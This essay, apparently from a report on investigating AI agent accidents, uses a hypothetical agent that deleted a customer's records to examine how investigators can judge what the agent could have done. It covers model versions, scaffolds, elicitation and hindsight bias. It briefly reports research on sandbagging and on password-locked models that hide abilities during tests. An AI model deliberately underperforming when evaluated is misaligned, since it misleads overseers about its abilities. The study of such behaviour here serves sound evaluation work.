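DeepSeek kept the name deepseek-chat through ten documented releases in nineteen months. All nine developers that Abraham and Bucknall examined offer versioned names through their APIs, but only two publicly list which snapshot each alias currently points to. None of the seven that also run a chatbot disclose which snapshot the chatbot uses. The hosting company matters too. For example, Microsoft's Azure applies a content filter by default that OpenAI's own API does not.

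### The same model from week to week

A model's performance can vary considerably while its weights stay the same. *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three faults in Anthropic's serving software. From 5 August 2025, some requests to Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers configured for much longer contexts, which made the replies worse. The fault affected 0.8% of requests at first and 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. Follow-up requests tended to go to the same wrong server, so the fault could affect most of an agent's run.

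Another fault occasionally made very unlikely tokens probable, which put Thai or Chinese characters into English replies and syntax errors into code. The third fault could remove the most probable token from consideration, depending on unrelated details such as whether debugging tools were switched on. Anthropic's tests missed the decline in quality, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Its engineers suspected that the third fault had also affected Sonnet 4 but never reproduced it there.

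If the firm's accident had happened on 31 August, re-runs in October would have used the right model ID but on repaired software, and could have made the agent look more reliable than it was that day. Anthropic tells customers that if a stable model ID starts behaving differently, the most likely cause is a change in the infrastructure. Investigators therefore need the developer's record of faults for the date of the accident.

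Claude Code's quality problems in spring 2026 came from the scaffold, according to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*. Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium on 4 March and reversed this on 7 April. On 26 March it introduced a bug that, once a session had been idle for an hour, kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning from the context, so the agent had less and less record of why it had chosen its actions. Anthropic fixed the bug on 10 April. On 16 April it added an instruction to keep text between tool calls to 25 words, then withdrew it on 20 April after one evaluation showed a 3% drop.

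None of these changes affected the API, so someone who tested Claude Opus 4.6 there would have found nothing wrong. Because of the bug, a transcript saved on the user's computer could still contain reasoning that the model no longer received.

Changing a model's reasoning settings can greatly change its behavior, even if its weights stay the same. For *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Jerry Kaplan trained a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, on medical advice, three-quarters of it subtly harmful. The model then gave harmful answers to 2% of new medical questions with reasoning on and 42% with it off. Changing from high to medium effort in an ordinary product would probably matter much less, because Kaplan had trained this model to misbehave and switched its reasoning off completely.

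### Detecting a change

In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023), Chen, Zaharia and Zou compared the March and June versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on seven kinds of task. GPT-4's accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84% to 51%, while GPT-3.5 improved greatly on the same task. GPT-4 had also become worse at following instructions, which helped explain many of the other changes.

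Chen, Zaharia and Zou knew which versions they were comparing. Detecting an unannounced change is harder. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) treats the problem as a statistical test of whether the model's parameters are the same at two different times. The test can raise a false alarm or miss a real change. It also needs outputs collected at the earlier time, which the bookkeeping firm won't have unless it saved some before the accident.

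One way to check whether a model has changed is to compare the probabilities it gives to tokens, which can reveal differences too small to show in the text. These probabilities vary slightly even when the model is unchanged, so *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) uses statistical methods to separate that noise from real changes. But in that study, only 23% of the endpoints reachable through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned the probabilities.

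*API-TAIL* (2026) needs only the text of the replies. It checks how surprising each reply would be if the claimed model had written it. If an honest provider changes the temperature, all the replies shift together, whereas a substitute model writes some replies that remain surprising at every temperature. An audit takes 200 requests and costs less than $0.16 in API charges. The paper tests the method on 26 honest endpoints and six substitute models, and reports that other tests allowing for the same legitimate settings had no power to detect substitution when it affected 10% of 200 requests. Anthropic's routing fault affected less than 1% of requests for most of August, so a small audit could easily have missed it.

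Kaplan's method is to ask a model the same questions before and after a possible change and compare how often it behaves well. To measure false alarms, he asked 40 model set-ups each question twice without changing anything. On questions about self-interest, two of the 40 comparisons showed a significant difference, the 5% expected by chance. With 180 questions, the method had an 80% chance of detecting a shift of about 3 percentage points in a model that nearly always gave the same kind of answer. For models whose answers varied more, the shift had to be 6.5 to 11 points.

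If a test detects a change, the firm should stop treating the two versions as the same agent, but it won't know whether the change affected how the agent handles backups. In a preliminary experiment, Kaplan found clear shifts on two of seven kinds of question, while the overall score did not change. The firm's own test should therefore consist of jobs that involve copying and deleting folders.

### How long outsiders can run an old version

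Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* commits the company to keeping the weights of all its publicly released models for at least as long as it exists. This also applies to models it deploys for significant internal use after making the commitment. Anthropic does not promise that outsiders will be able to run the preserved models. According to its *Model deprecations*, customers get at least 60 days' notice before a public model is retired, and requests to the model fail after retirement. Claude Sonnet 4.5 retired on 30 November 2026, 61 days after the announcement and 14 months after the date in its model ID. According to *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*, that model remains available to paying users and, on request, through the API, but Anthropic has not committed to doing the same for other models.

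OpenAI gives at least six months' notice before withdrawing generally available models and at least three months' notice for specialised variants, but it may withdraw previews with about two weeks' notice. It can shorten any of these periods for safety or compliance reasons. Some customers may be able to pay for dedicated capacity after the shutdown date. OpenAI's deprecation policy doesn't commit it to keeping the weights.

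Google says that its stable models "usually don't change", and it gives at least two weeks' notice before withdrawing a preview model. Google Cloud lists one version of Gemini 1.5 Pro as retired exactly a year after its release.

A model withdrawn by its developer may still be available elsewhere. Abraham and Bucknall found that Amazon's Bedrock service listed Claude 3 Haiku for 143 days after Anthropic retired it from its own API. A firm whose agent runs on an open-weight model can keep a copy of the weights.

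Even if the model is still available, other parts of the set-up may not be. Anthropic removed the temperature setting from the version of its API dated 21 October 2026, so a re-run that needs a particular temperature has to use an older API version. OpenAI scheduled its stored prompts and evaluation dashboard to shut down on 30 November 2026, and a customer may have kept the only copy of an old prompt or test result there. After an accident, the firm should check these dates and run its instructed tests while it still can.

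If the developer alone still has the weights, it could run the tests for the firm, but the firm would have to trust the developer to use the right snapshot. Abraham and Bucknall found no developer that lets outsiders verify that the model they are using is the one described in the developer's published safety tests. The hosting company Replicate makes a stronger check possible by identifying each deployment with a hash, a code calculated from its contents. A user can later use the hash to check that nothing in the deployment has changed.

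### What a successor's behaviour proves

Suppose the developer had withdrawn the snapshot before the firm ran any tests. The investigators restore the situation at step 9 and run the current version instead, without mentioning backups. It makes a complete backup in 30 of 50 runs, which puts its true rate between about 46% and 72%. This result does not by itself show that the earlier version could have made one too.

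The 30 backups show what the successor tends to do, but they don't establish whether the earlier version could have made a backup. The earlier version may have copied folders well but rarely thought to do so, and the update only made it more cautious. Or it may have mishandled large copies until the update added that skill.

The result is still weak evidence of the earlier version's ability. Suppose the investigators start out undecided. They estimate that a successor would make this many backups 40% of the time if the earlier version had the ability and 30% of the time if it didn't. Their confidence that it had the ability then rises from 50% to:

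(0.5 × 0.4) / (0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 57%

Testing the original snapshot would have settled the matter, had the firm been able to do it. That snapshot made backups in none of 50 unprompted runs but in 47 of 50 runs when instructed, so it had the ability to make them.

In one real case, testing only the successor model would have been misleading. After finding the bug that deleted Claude's reasoning, Anthropic gave its automated code reviewer the faulty code changes and the related code needed to understand them. The reviewer found the bug when running on Opus 4.7 but not when running on Opus 4.6. If Opus 4.6 had already been withdrawn, someone might have concluded from the Opus 4.7 result that a review in March, before Opus 4.7 was released, should have caught the bug. Anthropic doesn't report how many attempts each version had, so the Opus 4.6 result may come from a single attempt.

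A successor's failure is also weak evidence of what the original model could do, because updates can make a model worse at a task, as happened to GPT-4 with prime numbers. The successor may also fail because a new safety filter blocks the command or because the old scaffold doesn't suit it. Anthropic says each model behaves slightly differently and that it adjusts its scaffold before each release. But if the successor is given a new scaffold, both the model and the scaffold differ from those in the incident.

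When the successor fails at a precaution, the reason can be more informative than the failure itself. If its copies all stop at the scaffold's time limit, a single copy command from the earlier version would have stopped there too. Investigators can also measure the effect of a forced backup without the original model, but the effect of a forced file listing depends much more on the version, because the agent has to react to the file names.

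### How the accident can affect the next version

The successor may make more backups because of the accident itself. The developer might train on the firm's transcript, if the developer's terms allow it, or build training exercises around similar deletions. News reports and the firm's account could enter the text used to train later models. Someone could also add "back up before deleting" to the scaffold's prompt, which would change the agent's behaviour without any training. Even if none of this happened, an agent with a search tool could find a report of the accident during the re-run.

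If the successor's training data ended before the accident, training cannot have taught it anything about the case. The investigators need that end date for every stage of training, because a developer may add newer examples after the main stage. The investigators can also change the folder's name, the customer and the size of the files. If the backup rate then falls from 60% to 20%, the successor may be responding to details of the known case. If the rate doesn't change, the successor probably hasn't memorised those details, but it may still have learned a general lesson from this accident or others like it.

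### Linking the two versions

Results from a successor are more useful if the firm has stored results from both versions on the same tasks. OpenAI advises customers to run representative requests on both the old and new models before switching. A firm that keeps the outputs could later use them to estimate how the old version would have done:

old version at step 9 ≈ new version at step 9 + (old version on stored tasks − new version on stored tasks)

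Suppose that before the old version was withdrawn, the firm instructed both versions to make backups in 200 test jobs. The old version succeeded in 180 (90%) and the new one in 190 (95%). After the accident, the new version succeeds in 48 of 50 instructed re-runs from step 9 (96%). Subtracting the 5-point gap between the versions gives an estimate of 91% for the old version, with a 95% interval of roughly 84% to 98%. This would pass the firm's 80% threshold.

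The interval is valid only if the gap between the versions is the same at step 9 as in the stored jobs. If those jobs involved only small folders, the old version could have been much worse at copying 38 gigabytes, and the calculation would not show it. Stored jobs that involved large folders and used the same scaffold would support the estimate much better. As with the threshold, the firm should decide in advance which stored jobs count.

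An intermediate snapshot can also help, particularly one released after the version that caused the accident but before the accident itself. Its behaviour can't be the result of training on the accident, and fewer changes separate it from the missing version. The evidence is stronger still if a snapshot older than the missing version can also take the precaution when instructed. The missing version would then have lacked the ability only if one update had removed it and a later one had restored it. That is possible, but it requires a more specific explanation than a single improvement between two versions.

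### Safety measures taken after an accident

US courts restrict a similar inference. Under Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, if someone takes a measure that would have made an earlier harm less likely, the other side cannot use it to prove negligence, culpable conduct, a product defect or the need for a warning. The committee that drafted the rule gave two reasons. The first is that a later repair is weak evidence of fault, because people also make repairs after accidents that were nobody's fault. The committee quoted an English judge's objection to the idea that "because the world gets wiser as it gets older, therefore it was foolish before". The second reason, which it gave more weight, is that people might delay safety improvements if these could be used against them in court.

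Both reasons apply to updates to AI models. The fact that a successor makes backups doesn't prove that its predecessor was at fault, and a developer that expected an update to be treated as proof of fault might delay it.

The rule has exceptions. A court may admit a later measure to challenge a witness's credibility or, if the other side disputes these points, to prove ownership, control or the feasibility of precautions. In a case against the developer, the question could be whether it was feasible to build a more careful agent. The successor is good evidence of that, at least if the necessary techniques existed at the time. It is much weaker evidence that the old agent could have copied the folder at step 9, which is the inference the firm's investigators should avoid.

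Courts have also had to decide what counts as disputing feasibility. In *Tuer v. McDonald* (1997), Maryland's highest court applied the state's version of the rule to the death of a patient whose doctors had stopped a blood-thinning drug before an operation. The hospital later began keeping patients on the drug until they entered the operating room. A surgeon testified that restarting the drug while the operation was delayed would have been unsafe. The court held that he had disputed whether restarting it was wise, not whether it was possible, so the exception didn't apply.

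Rule 407 governs evidence in federal court and doesn't restrict the firm's internal investigation. Most federal courts that have considered the question also don't apply it to measures taken by someone who isn't a party to the lawsuit. If the customer sued only the bookkeeping firm, the court might therefore admit evidence of the developer's update. The firm would then have to explain why the new version's 30 backups are weak evidence about the old one.

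## Did the agent lack the ability, or did its set-up fail to bring it out?

Suppose the agent had made no complete backup in any of the bookkeeping firm's 50 instructed re-runs. The investigators used the right snapshot, and 50 failures in a row are too many to blame on chance. But their own test software could have caused the failures, for instance by cutting off part of the instructions or discarding the agent's earlier reasoning, so the re-runs alone wouldn't show that the agent couldn't have made a backup at step 9.

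The elicitation gap is the difference between what a model showed in one set-up and what it can do in a better one. Because of it, failure in a re-run is weaker evidence than success. If the agent makes a complete backup, it can do so with the help it had. If it doesn't, either the agent or the set-up could be responsible, and more runs won't tell the investigators which, because a faulty set-up spoils all of them. Suppose they start undecided and see a 30% chance that their set-up would completely hide the ability if the agent had it. After 50 failures, the probability that the agent has the ability is still:

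(0.5 × 0.3) / (0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 1) = 23%

Another 50 failures in the same set-up would hardly change this figure.

### One model, two scores

In September 2026, ARC Prize published two scores on the same day for OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar turn-based games in which the player has to work out the rules and the goal. The model scored 62.7% on one harness and 99.9% on another, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

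The Standard harness gives every company's models the same minimal interface, and a model keeps only the notes it selects to carry forward. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models. It preserves the model's reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations instead of dropping their oldest parts.

The two headline scores come from different reasoning-effort settings, but the gap is at least as striking when the setting is the same:

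| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |

Someone who had tested Astra only at low effort on the Standard harness would have thought it bad at these games. When Astra solved the same game at the same effort on both harnesses, the Provider Adapter runs used 49% fewer tokens in total, so extra computing doesn't explain the difference between the harnesses.

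OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had suggested an explanation in July, when its GPT-5.6 Sol model scored 13.3% on the public games. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each turn from a record of its moves and some brief notes. Once the conversation passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest messages. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and condensed the history, the score rose to 38.3%. OpenAI has an interest in a higher score, but ARC Prize's own runs with Astra later supported the same explanation.

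ARC Prize now reports both kinds of result because the Standard harness compares models on equal terms, while the Provider Adapter shows how well a model does with its developer's own tools. An accident investigator needs results from the set-up the agent actually had. The re-runs will probably understate what the agent could do if the bookkeeping firm's scaffold kept the model's reasoning and the re-run software discards it, and overstate it if the reverse is true.

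### How much scaffolds, budgets and training matter

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models for dangerous abilities, so it tries hard not to underestimate what they can do. AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* lists ways to bring out a model's abilities, including prompts that break a task into parts, access to tools, choosing the best of several answers, and having copies of the model criticise each other. It cites research in which such techniques improved performance by the same amount as training with 5 to 20 times more compute would.

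Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, ran five models in three scaffolds on 139 questions that require browsing, reading files and reasoning over several steps. One scaffold let the model alternate between thinking and acting, another made it write a complete plan before using any tools, and the third divided the work between a planner, an actor and a rater. On the harder questions, Claude Opus 4.7's accuracy was 28 percentage points higher in its best scaffold than in its worst. That figure excludes runs with a known software fault. Counting those runs as wrong answers hid half the gap, reducing it to 14 points.

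Starace predicted that more capable models would depend less on their scaffolds, but on the harder questions Opus gained more from the structured scaffolds than Anthropic's smaller models did. The gap was only 6 points for GPT-5.5. The study has a single author, and about 6% of the planned runs never finished. The simplest scaffold also had a different browsing tool, which may account for some of the differences.

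More elaborate scaffolds don't always improve an agent's performance. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) compared two widely used coding scaffolds with METR's own general-purpose ones and found no significant difference in the length of task that Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 could complete. Gundlach, Brown and colleagues analysed leaderboard results for 18 models and found that the same change of scaffold made some models better at a task and others worse. Investigators therefore can't assume that an elaborate scaffold brings out everything a model can do.

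The effect of a larger token budget also varies between tests. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave six models much larger budgets than testers normally allow. Raising the limit from 1 million to 10 million tokens added an average of 11.7 percentage points on FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems. On SWE-Bench Pro, a software engineering test whose usual budget is already large, raising it from about 16 million to 30 million added only 0.3 points.

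A larger token budget can make a very large difference on long hacking tasks. AISI's *More compute, more capability* estimates how long a task can be, measured in a skilled person's time, for a model to succeed 80% of the time. For one recent model, this length rose from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours when the budget rose from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens. An accident investigation could afford such runs. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that a run with a limit of 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average, so 50 re-runs would cost about $500.

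Some failures are unrelated to the token budget. In *Agent in a Bottle* (2026), one agent decided that its workload contained 49 items when it contained millions. It delivered 49 answers and marked the task complete with nearly 4.95 million of its 5 million tokens unused. Investigators can usually tell from the transcript whether a run failed this way or was still making progress when it was cut off.

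Fine-tuning (further training on examples) can reveal abilities that prompts miss. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, 2024) studied models trained to imitate a much weaker model unless the prompt contained a password. Fine-tuning on a few high-quality demonstrations was often enough to recover the hidden abilities without the password. A model may also deliberately underperform when tested, which AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* calls sandbagging. Consistent failure therefore can't by itself establish that an agent lacked an ability.

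Fine-tuning is imperfect evidence that a model already had an ability, because it may teach the model something new. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) proposes a mathematical framework for separating teaching from elicitation. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) uses a simpler test. It calls an ability latent if prompting or adjusting the model's internal activity can bring it out, and absent if the model needs training to acquire it. If fine-tuning on five demonstrations made the firm's agent good at backups, the agent probably had most of the skill already. But nobody could have retrained it between steps 8 and 9, so this result wouldn't show that the backup was feasible.

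### Which faults should investigators repair?

When a re-run fails, the investigators have to decide whether to fix the cause and try again. In its guidelines for testers, METR (2024) separates "spurious" failures from "real" ones. A failure is spurious if it has an easy fix that would work for almost any task, such as a bug that cuts off the instructions or a wrongly set time limit. It is real if there is no obvious fix, as when a model misunderstands a difficult technical concept. METR advises testers to repair every spurious failure, or count the run as a success, so that only real failures remain. It calls these categories informed guesses that it had not tested experimentally.

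The guidelines are meant for measuring what a model could do after moderate improvement, since a user or a thief might make those improvements. The firm needs to know what its agent could do on Tuesday, so it should fix only faults that the agent didn't have then. If the re-run software cuts off the instructions and the firm's scaffold didn't, the investigators should fix the bug and discard the affected runs. If the firm's scaffold had the same bug, the bug was part of the agent, and fixing it would mean testing a different agent.

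Scoring errors are easier to deal with because they are never the agent's fault. In METR's comparison of coding scaffolds, the scoring code rejected some correct answers for containing extra spaces or line breaks, so the researcher rescored those runs. The firm's backup check could similarly reject a complete backup if it searched only for a folder called export_cache and the agent had named its copy export_cache_backup.

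Investigators also need to be careful with the step budget. If the agent runs out of steps in a re-run with Tuesday's limit, that is evidence that it lacked the ability in its actual set-up. But if it fails because the investigators allowed only ten more steps to save money, the run isn't evidence of what it could have done with the 31 steps it had left.

### When the prompt supplies the missing idea

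Investigators can also make the opposite mistake and credit the agent with an idea they gave it. How serious this is depends on the precaution. An agent that knows how to copy files needs little help beyond the suggestion to make a copy. But suppose an agent corrupts a set of invoices because line 212 of a program uses the wrong time zone. If the investigators tell it to check the time zone on line 212, they have located the fault for it, so its success shows little about whether it could have found the fault itself.

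METR's guidelines count a failure as spurious if the model failed because it lacked general advice that could go into the prompt for every task, such as "check your work before submitting it". They count it as real if the model failed because it lacked a hint specific to the task, such as "check line 212".

*Where MLLMs Fail and Why* (2026) expresses a similar distinction as a formula. For a task X that depends on certain prerequisites, a model's capability is:

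Cap(X; a) = P(X = 1 | do(A = a))

Here X = 1 means success, and do(A = a) means that the tester has put the prerequisites into state a. The result is the model's natural capability if the tester supplies nothing, and its intrinsic capability if the tester supplies the correct prerequisites. For the invoices, the prerequisite is knowing where the fault is. A model could have an intrinsic capability of 98% and a natural capability of 5%, and reporting only the 98% would greatly overstate what it could have done alone.

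Feedback during a run can also give the agent information it didn't have. McFadyen and colleagues let models submit answers repeatedly to Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions. Repeated attempts added 25.2 percentage points when the model learned after each answer whether it was right, but only 9.3 when it didn't. If an investigator tells the firm's agent that its copy is missing 200 files, the agent may well finish the job, but nobody would have told it that on Tuesday.

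### A series of hints at step 9

The investigators can find out how much help the agent needs by giving it progressively more specific hints. The firm already has results for no hint and for an instruction that names the backup. It now adds a general reminder between the two, again with invented results:

| What the investigators add at step 9 | Complete backups | What the result measures |
|---|---|---|
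| Nothing | 0 of 50 | How often the agent makes a backup as things stood |
| "Before you do anything irreversible, consider how you would recover from a mistake." | 18 of 50 | How often it thinks of a backup and completes it once it considers the risk |
| "Copy this folder to another disk first." | 47 of 50 | How often it succeeds when it tries |

The reminder contains no information about export_cache and would suit almost any task. Some developers already use one like it. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) reproduces a standing instruction for an agent to consider whether an action is reversible and to check with the user before deleting files.

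Whether the agent "could have" made a backup depends on what "could have" means. If it means that a backup was reasonably likely as things stood, the first row shows that the agent could not have made one. The meaning that suits the firm's rule is that the agent would have succeeded had it tried. In that sense it could have made a backup, because the third row shows 47 successes in 50, which is above the 80% threshold.

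The middle row is harder to interpret. A rate of 18 in 50 has a 95% interval of about 24% to 50%, far below the threshold. But people are often at fault for not thinking of something they had good reason to consider, and the firm's rule would mean little if it excused agents for the same failure. That weighs against applying the threshold to this row, even though an agent can't try a precaution it hasn't thought of. If the agent completes 94% of the backups it attempts, 18 complete backups imply about 19 attempts, so its main weakness was that it usually didn't try.

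The 18 backups help answer the objection that the investigators gave the agent an idea it could never have had on its own. Given the contents of its context and a reminder to think about mistakes, the agent made a backup in about a third of the runs. The remaining 32 runs may include some in which it took a different precaution, such as asking the employee, and the firm should report those separately. If the reminder had produced no precautions, the objection would be much stronger.

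The reminder may work for reasons other than its content. Its timing may matter, since the firm's standing instructions already told the agent to take every feasible precaution, but they were at the top of the context and the reminder came just before the deletion. A reminder may also make the agent think for longer. *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026) tested a scaffold that asked an agent to stop and report difficulties. Scores rose, but so did the amount of computing, and the experiment couldn't establish which part of the change was responsible. The firm could compare its reminder with the same words at the top of the context, and with a neutral prompt such as "Review your plan before continuing." If the neutral prompt works equally well, the agent needed even less help than the reminder gave it.

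Results from a single wording of a hint may also be a fluke. *The Master Key Hypothesis* counts a behaviour as a capability only if it survives minor changes to the prompt. The firm should therefore write several versions of each hint beforehand and report the results for all of them. None should mention what the folder contained.

### Judging the model or the agent as deployed

Suppose instead that the firm's scaffold had stopped every command after two minutes, which isn't long enough to copy 38 gigabytes. In 50 instructed re-runs, the agent makes only four complete backups, by running the copy in the background. When the investigators raise the limit to an hour, it makes 47. The model can clearly make the copy, but the two-minute limit usually prevents the deployed agent from finishing it.

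Investigators have good reason to judge the agent as deployed, because it didn't choose its scaffold. If they judged it by the best scaffold anyone could build, they would fault it for omitting precautions that its own tools didn't allow. The firm also gave the work to this particular combination of model and scaffold, and the customer cared about how reliable that combination was.

Investigators also have good reasons to measure what the model could do in a better set-up. If they tested only the deployed agent, they might report that it could not have made the backup and miss that a longer time limit would have fixed the problem. An owner could avoid adverse findings by running a capable model in a bad scaffold. The same model may also run in hundreds of other products, whose users would want to know whether the weakness is in the weights.

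Gundlach and colleagues recommend testing with the scaffold people will actually use if the aim is to predict ordinary performance, and taking the best result from several scaffolds if the aim is to find the maximum. A rule about feasible precautions concerns the actual scaffold, so the firm should base its verdict on the four backups in 50 and report the 47 separately as a result about the model.

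The deployed agent's ability includes any workaround it can find. The two-minute limit would not excuse the agent if it had made 46 backups by running the copy in the background, or if it could reliably have got a longer limit by asking the employee.

### Does the finding concern the agent or whoever configured it?

If the agent could have made a backup only with a longer time limit, it didn't break the rule by failing to make one. It may still have broken the rule by failing to list the folder's contents or ask the employee, since the limit affected neither. The finding about the backup concerns whoever set the limit, who might be the firm's administrator or the company that sold the scaffold. If the firm never changed a default, the finding might concern nobody in particular.

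A missing reminder affects only an agent's disposition, because it makes attempts rarer, whereas a short time limit reduces the agent's ability by making attempts fail. An agent that makes a backup 47 times out of 50 when instructed could have made one without the reminder, so its absence doesn't excuse the agent. The person who wrote the prompt may be at fault too, because adding one sentence would have made a backup much more likely.

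Some scaffolds discourage precautions. *V$^3$AST-Bench* (2026) found that instructions urging an agent to persist can override its decision to stop. In one example, a user asked an agent to remove the login requirement from customers' files. The agent wrote that this would expose sensitive data and considered pausing. If the firm's scaffold had told the agent to finish every task without interruption, the investigators should test the agent with and without that instruction. If the agent asked the employee in two of 50 runs with the instruction and in 40 of 50 without it, much of the responsibility would lie with whoever wrote it. The agent may still have been able to ask, which the investigators could test by adding a short direction to do so.

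A scaffold can also hide the consequences of an action. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 207 reports of agents damaging or leaking files and concluded that neither users nor agents can reliably recognise how a tool call will affect files. The firm's scaffold didn't show the agent what its command would delete, but that doesn't excuse the agent, which could have found out by listing the folder. If a tool had silently deleted a linked folder that no available command could reveal, the agent would have had much less reason to suspect a problem, and the investigators would need to look at who designed or chose the tool.

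The re-runs can show that a different setting would have made the backup possible, but not whether somebody should have chosen it. A two-minute limit stops faulty commands from running for hours, and an administrator might reasonably have set it before anyone asked the agent to handle large folders. To judge that decision, the investigators would need to know who controlled the limit, whether that person knew about the large folders, and what risks a longer limit would have carried.

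## How does knowing the outcome distort the judgement?

The bookkeeping firm's investigators know what was in export_cache, but the agent didn't at step 9. Knowing the contents can make the danger look more obvious than it was, and make the deletion look like a worse decision than it would if export_cache had really been a cache.

Psychologists distinguish hindsight bias from outcome bias. Hindsight bias distorts estimates of how likely or foreseeable the outcome was, so an investigator overestimates how clearly the agent could have seen the risk. Outcome bias distorts evaluations of the decision. *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (Aiyer, Kam and colleagues, 2023) describes it as rating a decision more favourably when it succeeds than when the same decision fails. An investigator with this bias may estimate the risk correctly and still judge the agent more harshly because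 the records are gone.

### What experiments have found

*Hindsight bias* describes a 1975 experiment in which the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave five groups of students an account of an 1814 conflict between the British and the Gurkhas. The conflict could have ended in four ways: a British victory, a Gurkha victory, a stalemate with a peace settlement, or a stalemate without one. Fischhoff told four of the groups that one of these had happened, a different one for each group, and told the fifth group no outcome. All five groups then estimated how likely they would have thought each outcome was. Each of the four groups rated the outcome it had been told as more likely than the fifth group did. At most one group was told the true outcome, so better knowledge of history can't explain the difference. MediaCat's *I knew it all along* gives the number of participants as 547.

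Attempts to repeat Fischhoff's work have had mixed results. *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in FORRT's database of replications, lists one success and two failures. The successful replication, *Retrospective and prospective hindsight bias* (2021), found the bias among 890 people. One of the failures is a preregistered study by Seda and colleagues (2025), who concluded that the original experiment has low replicability.

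The average effect is small. *The hindsight bias* (Christensen-Szalanski and Willham, 1991) combined 122 studies and found a correlation of 0.17 between knowing an outcome and rating it as likely, which corresponds to a shift of about 0.35 standard deviations. If half of a group of assessors would have called a risk too small to act on without knowing the outcome, a shift of that size would cut the share to about 37%. The effect varied with people's familiarity with the task and was unusually large for general-knowledge questions.

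The effect can be much larger when people judge whether somebody should have taken a precaution. Kamin and Rachlinski (1995), in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, asked participants whether a city should pay for protection against flood damage beside a river. One group considered the evidence at a hearing before any flood, and a second considered parallel evidence at a trial after a flood had caused damage. A third group also considered the trial, but with a warning from the judge that it is hard to estimate the likelihood of something that has already happened.

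According to Temple Law School's *When a Jury Easily Predicts the Past*, 24% of people who didn't know about a flood thought the city should hire people to tend a bridge over the winter, compared with 56.9% of those who did know. A judge's warning had no significant effect. The city could clearly have hired bridge tenders, so knowing about the flood changed people's view of whether the risk justified the precaution.

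Professional training doesn't remove the problem. Caplan, Posner and Cheney (1991), in *Effect of outcome on physician judgments of appropriateness of care*, asked 112 anaesthetists to review 21 cases in which a patient had been harmed. They wrote a second version of each case that kept the care identical but made a temporary injury permanent or a permanent injury temporary. The share of reviewers who rated the care appropriate fell by 31 percentage points when the injury was changed to permanent and rose by 28 points when it was changed to temporary. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on judicial decisions, also lists experiments that found hindsight bias in jurors and professional judges.

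An outcome can be evidence about a decision. For example, a patient's death may suggest that the doctor overlooked something. In the five studies reported in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) tried to rule out this reason for judging a decision by its outcome. They made clear that participants had all the relevant information the decision maker had, but participants still rated the thinking as better when the result was good. Aiyer and colleagues repeated the first of these experiments with 692 people, compared with 20 in the original, and found the same bias.

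*Twin-2K-500* (2025) repeated one of the cases with over 2,000 people. A doctor decides to operate on a man with a heart condition. In one version, 8% of patients die from the operation and this patient survives. In the other, only 2% die but this patient is one of them. On a scale from −3 (a very bad decision) to 3 (an excellent one), people rated the decision 1.66 on average when the patient survived and 0.88 when he died, even though the operation was safer in the second version. When the researchers asked again in a later survey, the averages were 1.64 and 1.04.

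### Where hindsight enters a judgement of feasibility

The investigators chose step 9 as the decision point because the records disappeared there. This is the right place to look for the agent's last chance to save them. But somebody who read the transcript from the beginning, without knowing how it ended, might have chosen step 7, where the agent first deleted a folder without looking inside. A report that discusses only step 9 makes the deletion look like a single glaring mistake, when the agent had already done the same thing twice without harm.

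Knowing the cause also affects which precautions the investigators list. They listed three that might have saved the records: listing the folder's contents, making a copy and asking the employee. Somebody who didn't know the cause might also have suggested checking whether a program was using the folder, whether another folder linked to it, or whether the company had to keep its files for tax purposes. Each check may be feasible by itself, but a dozen checks at three steps each would have taken 36 steps, and the agent had only 31 left. The investigators therefore need to ask whether the agent had reason to choose the precautions that would have worked, without yet knowing which ones would. This is easy to show for listing the contents, since almost anybody would include that in a list of checks before a deletion.

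Hindsight can also make a warning look clearer than it was. Suppose the agent had come across 400 folders with "cache" in their names in earlier jobs, and 398 of them (99.5%) held only temporary files. The name was then a reliable guide, but an investigator who has just spent a week on an exception may see it as simply misleading.

Part of this change of mind can be reasonable. Suppose the firm had no such figures and thought it equally likely that 0.1% or 5% of these folders held something valuable. It would have estimated the risk at about 2.6%. Once one such folder has turned out to hold records, the 5% figure is far more plausible and the estimate rises to 4.9%. The firm should use the new estimate for future deletions but judge the agent by the earlier one, because the evidence for the new estimate came from the loss and wasn't available at step 9. Even a 2.6% risk of destroying a customer's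 records may be a good reason to run one command.

The wording of a report can show where hindsight has distorted its judgement. *BAIT* (2026), a test of whether language models can find passages in news that bias readers, gives "they should have known" as one sign of hindsight bias. Another is quoting early warnings while leaving out the uncertainty at the time. If the firm's report mentions that export_cache was suspiciously large, it should also mention that the two previous folders with similar names really had been caches.

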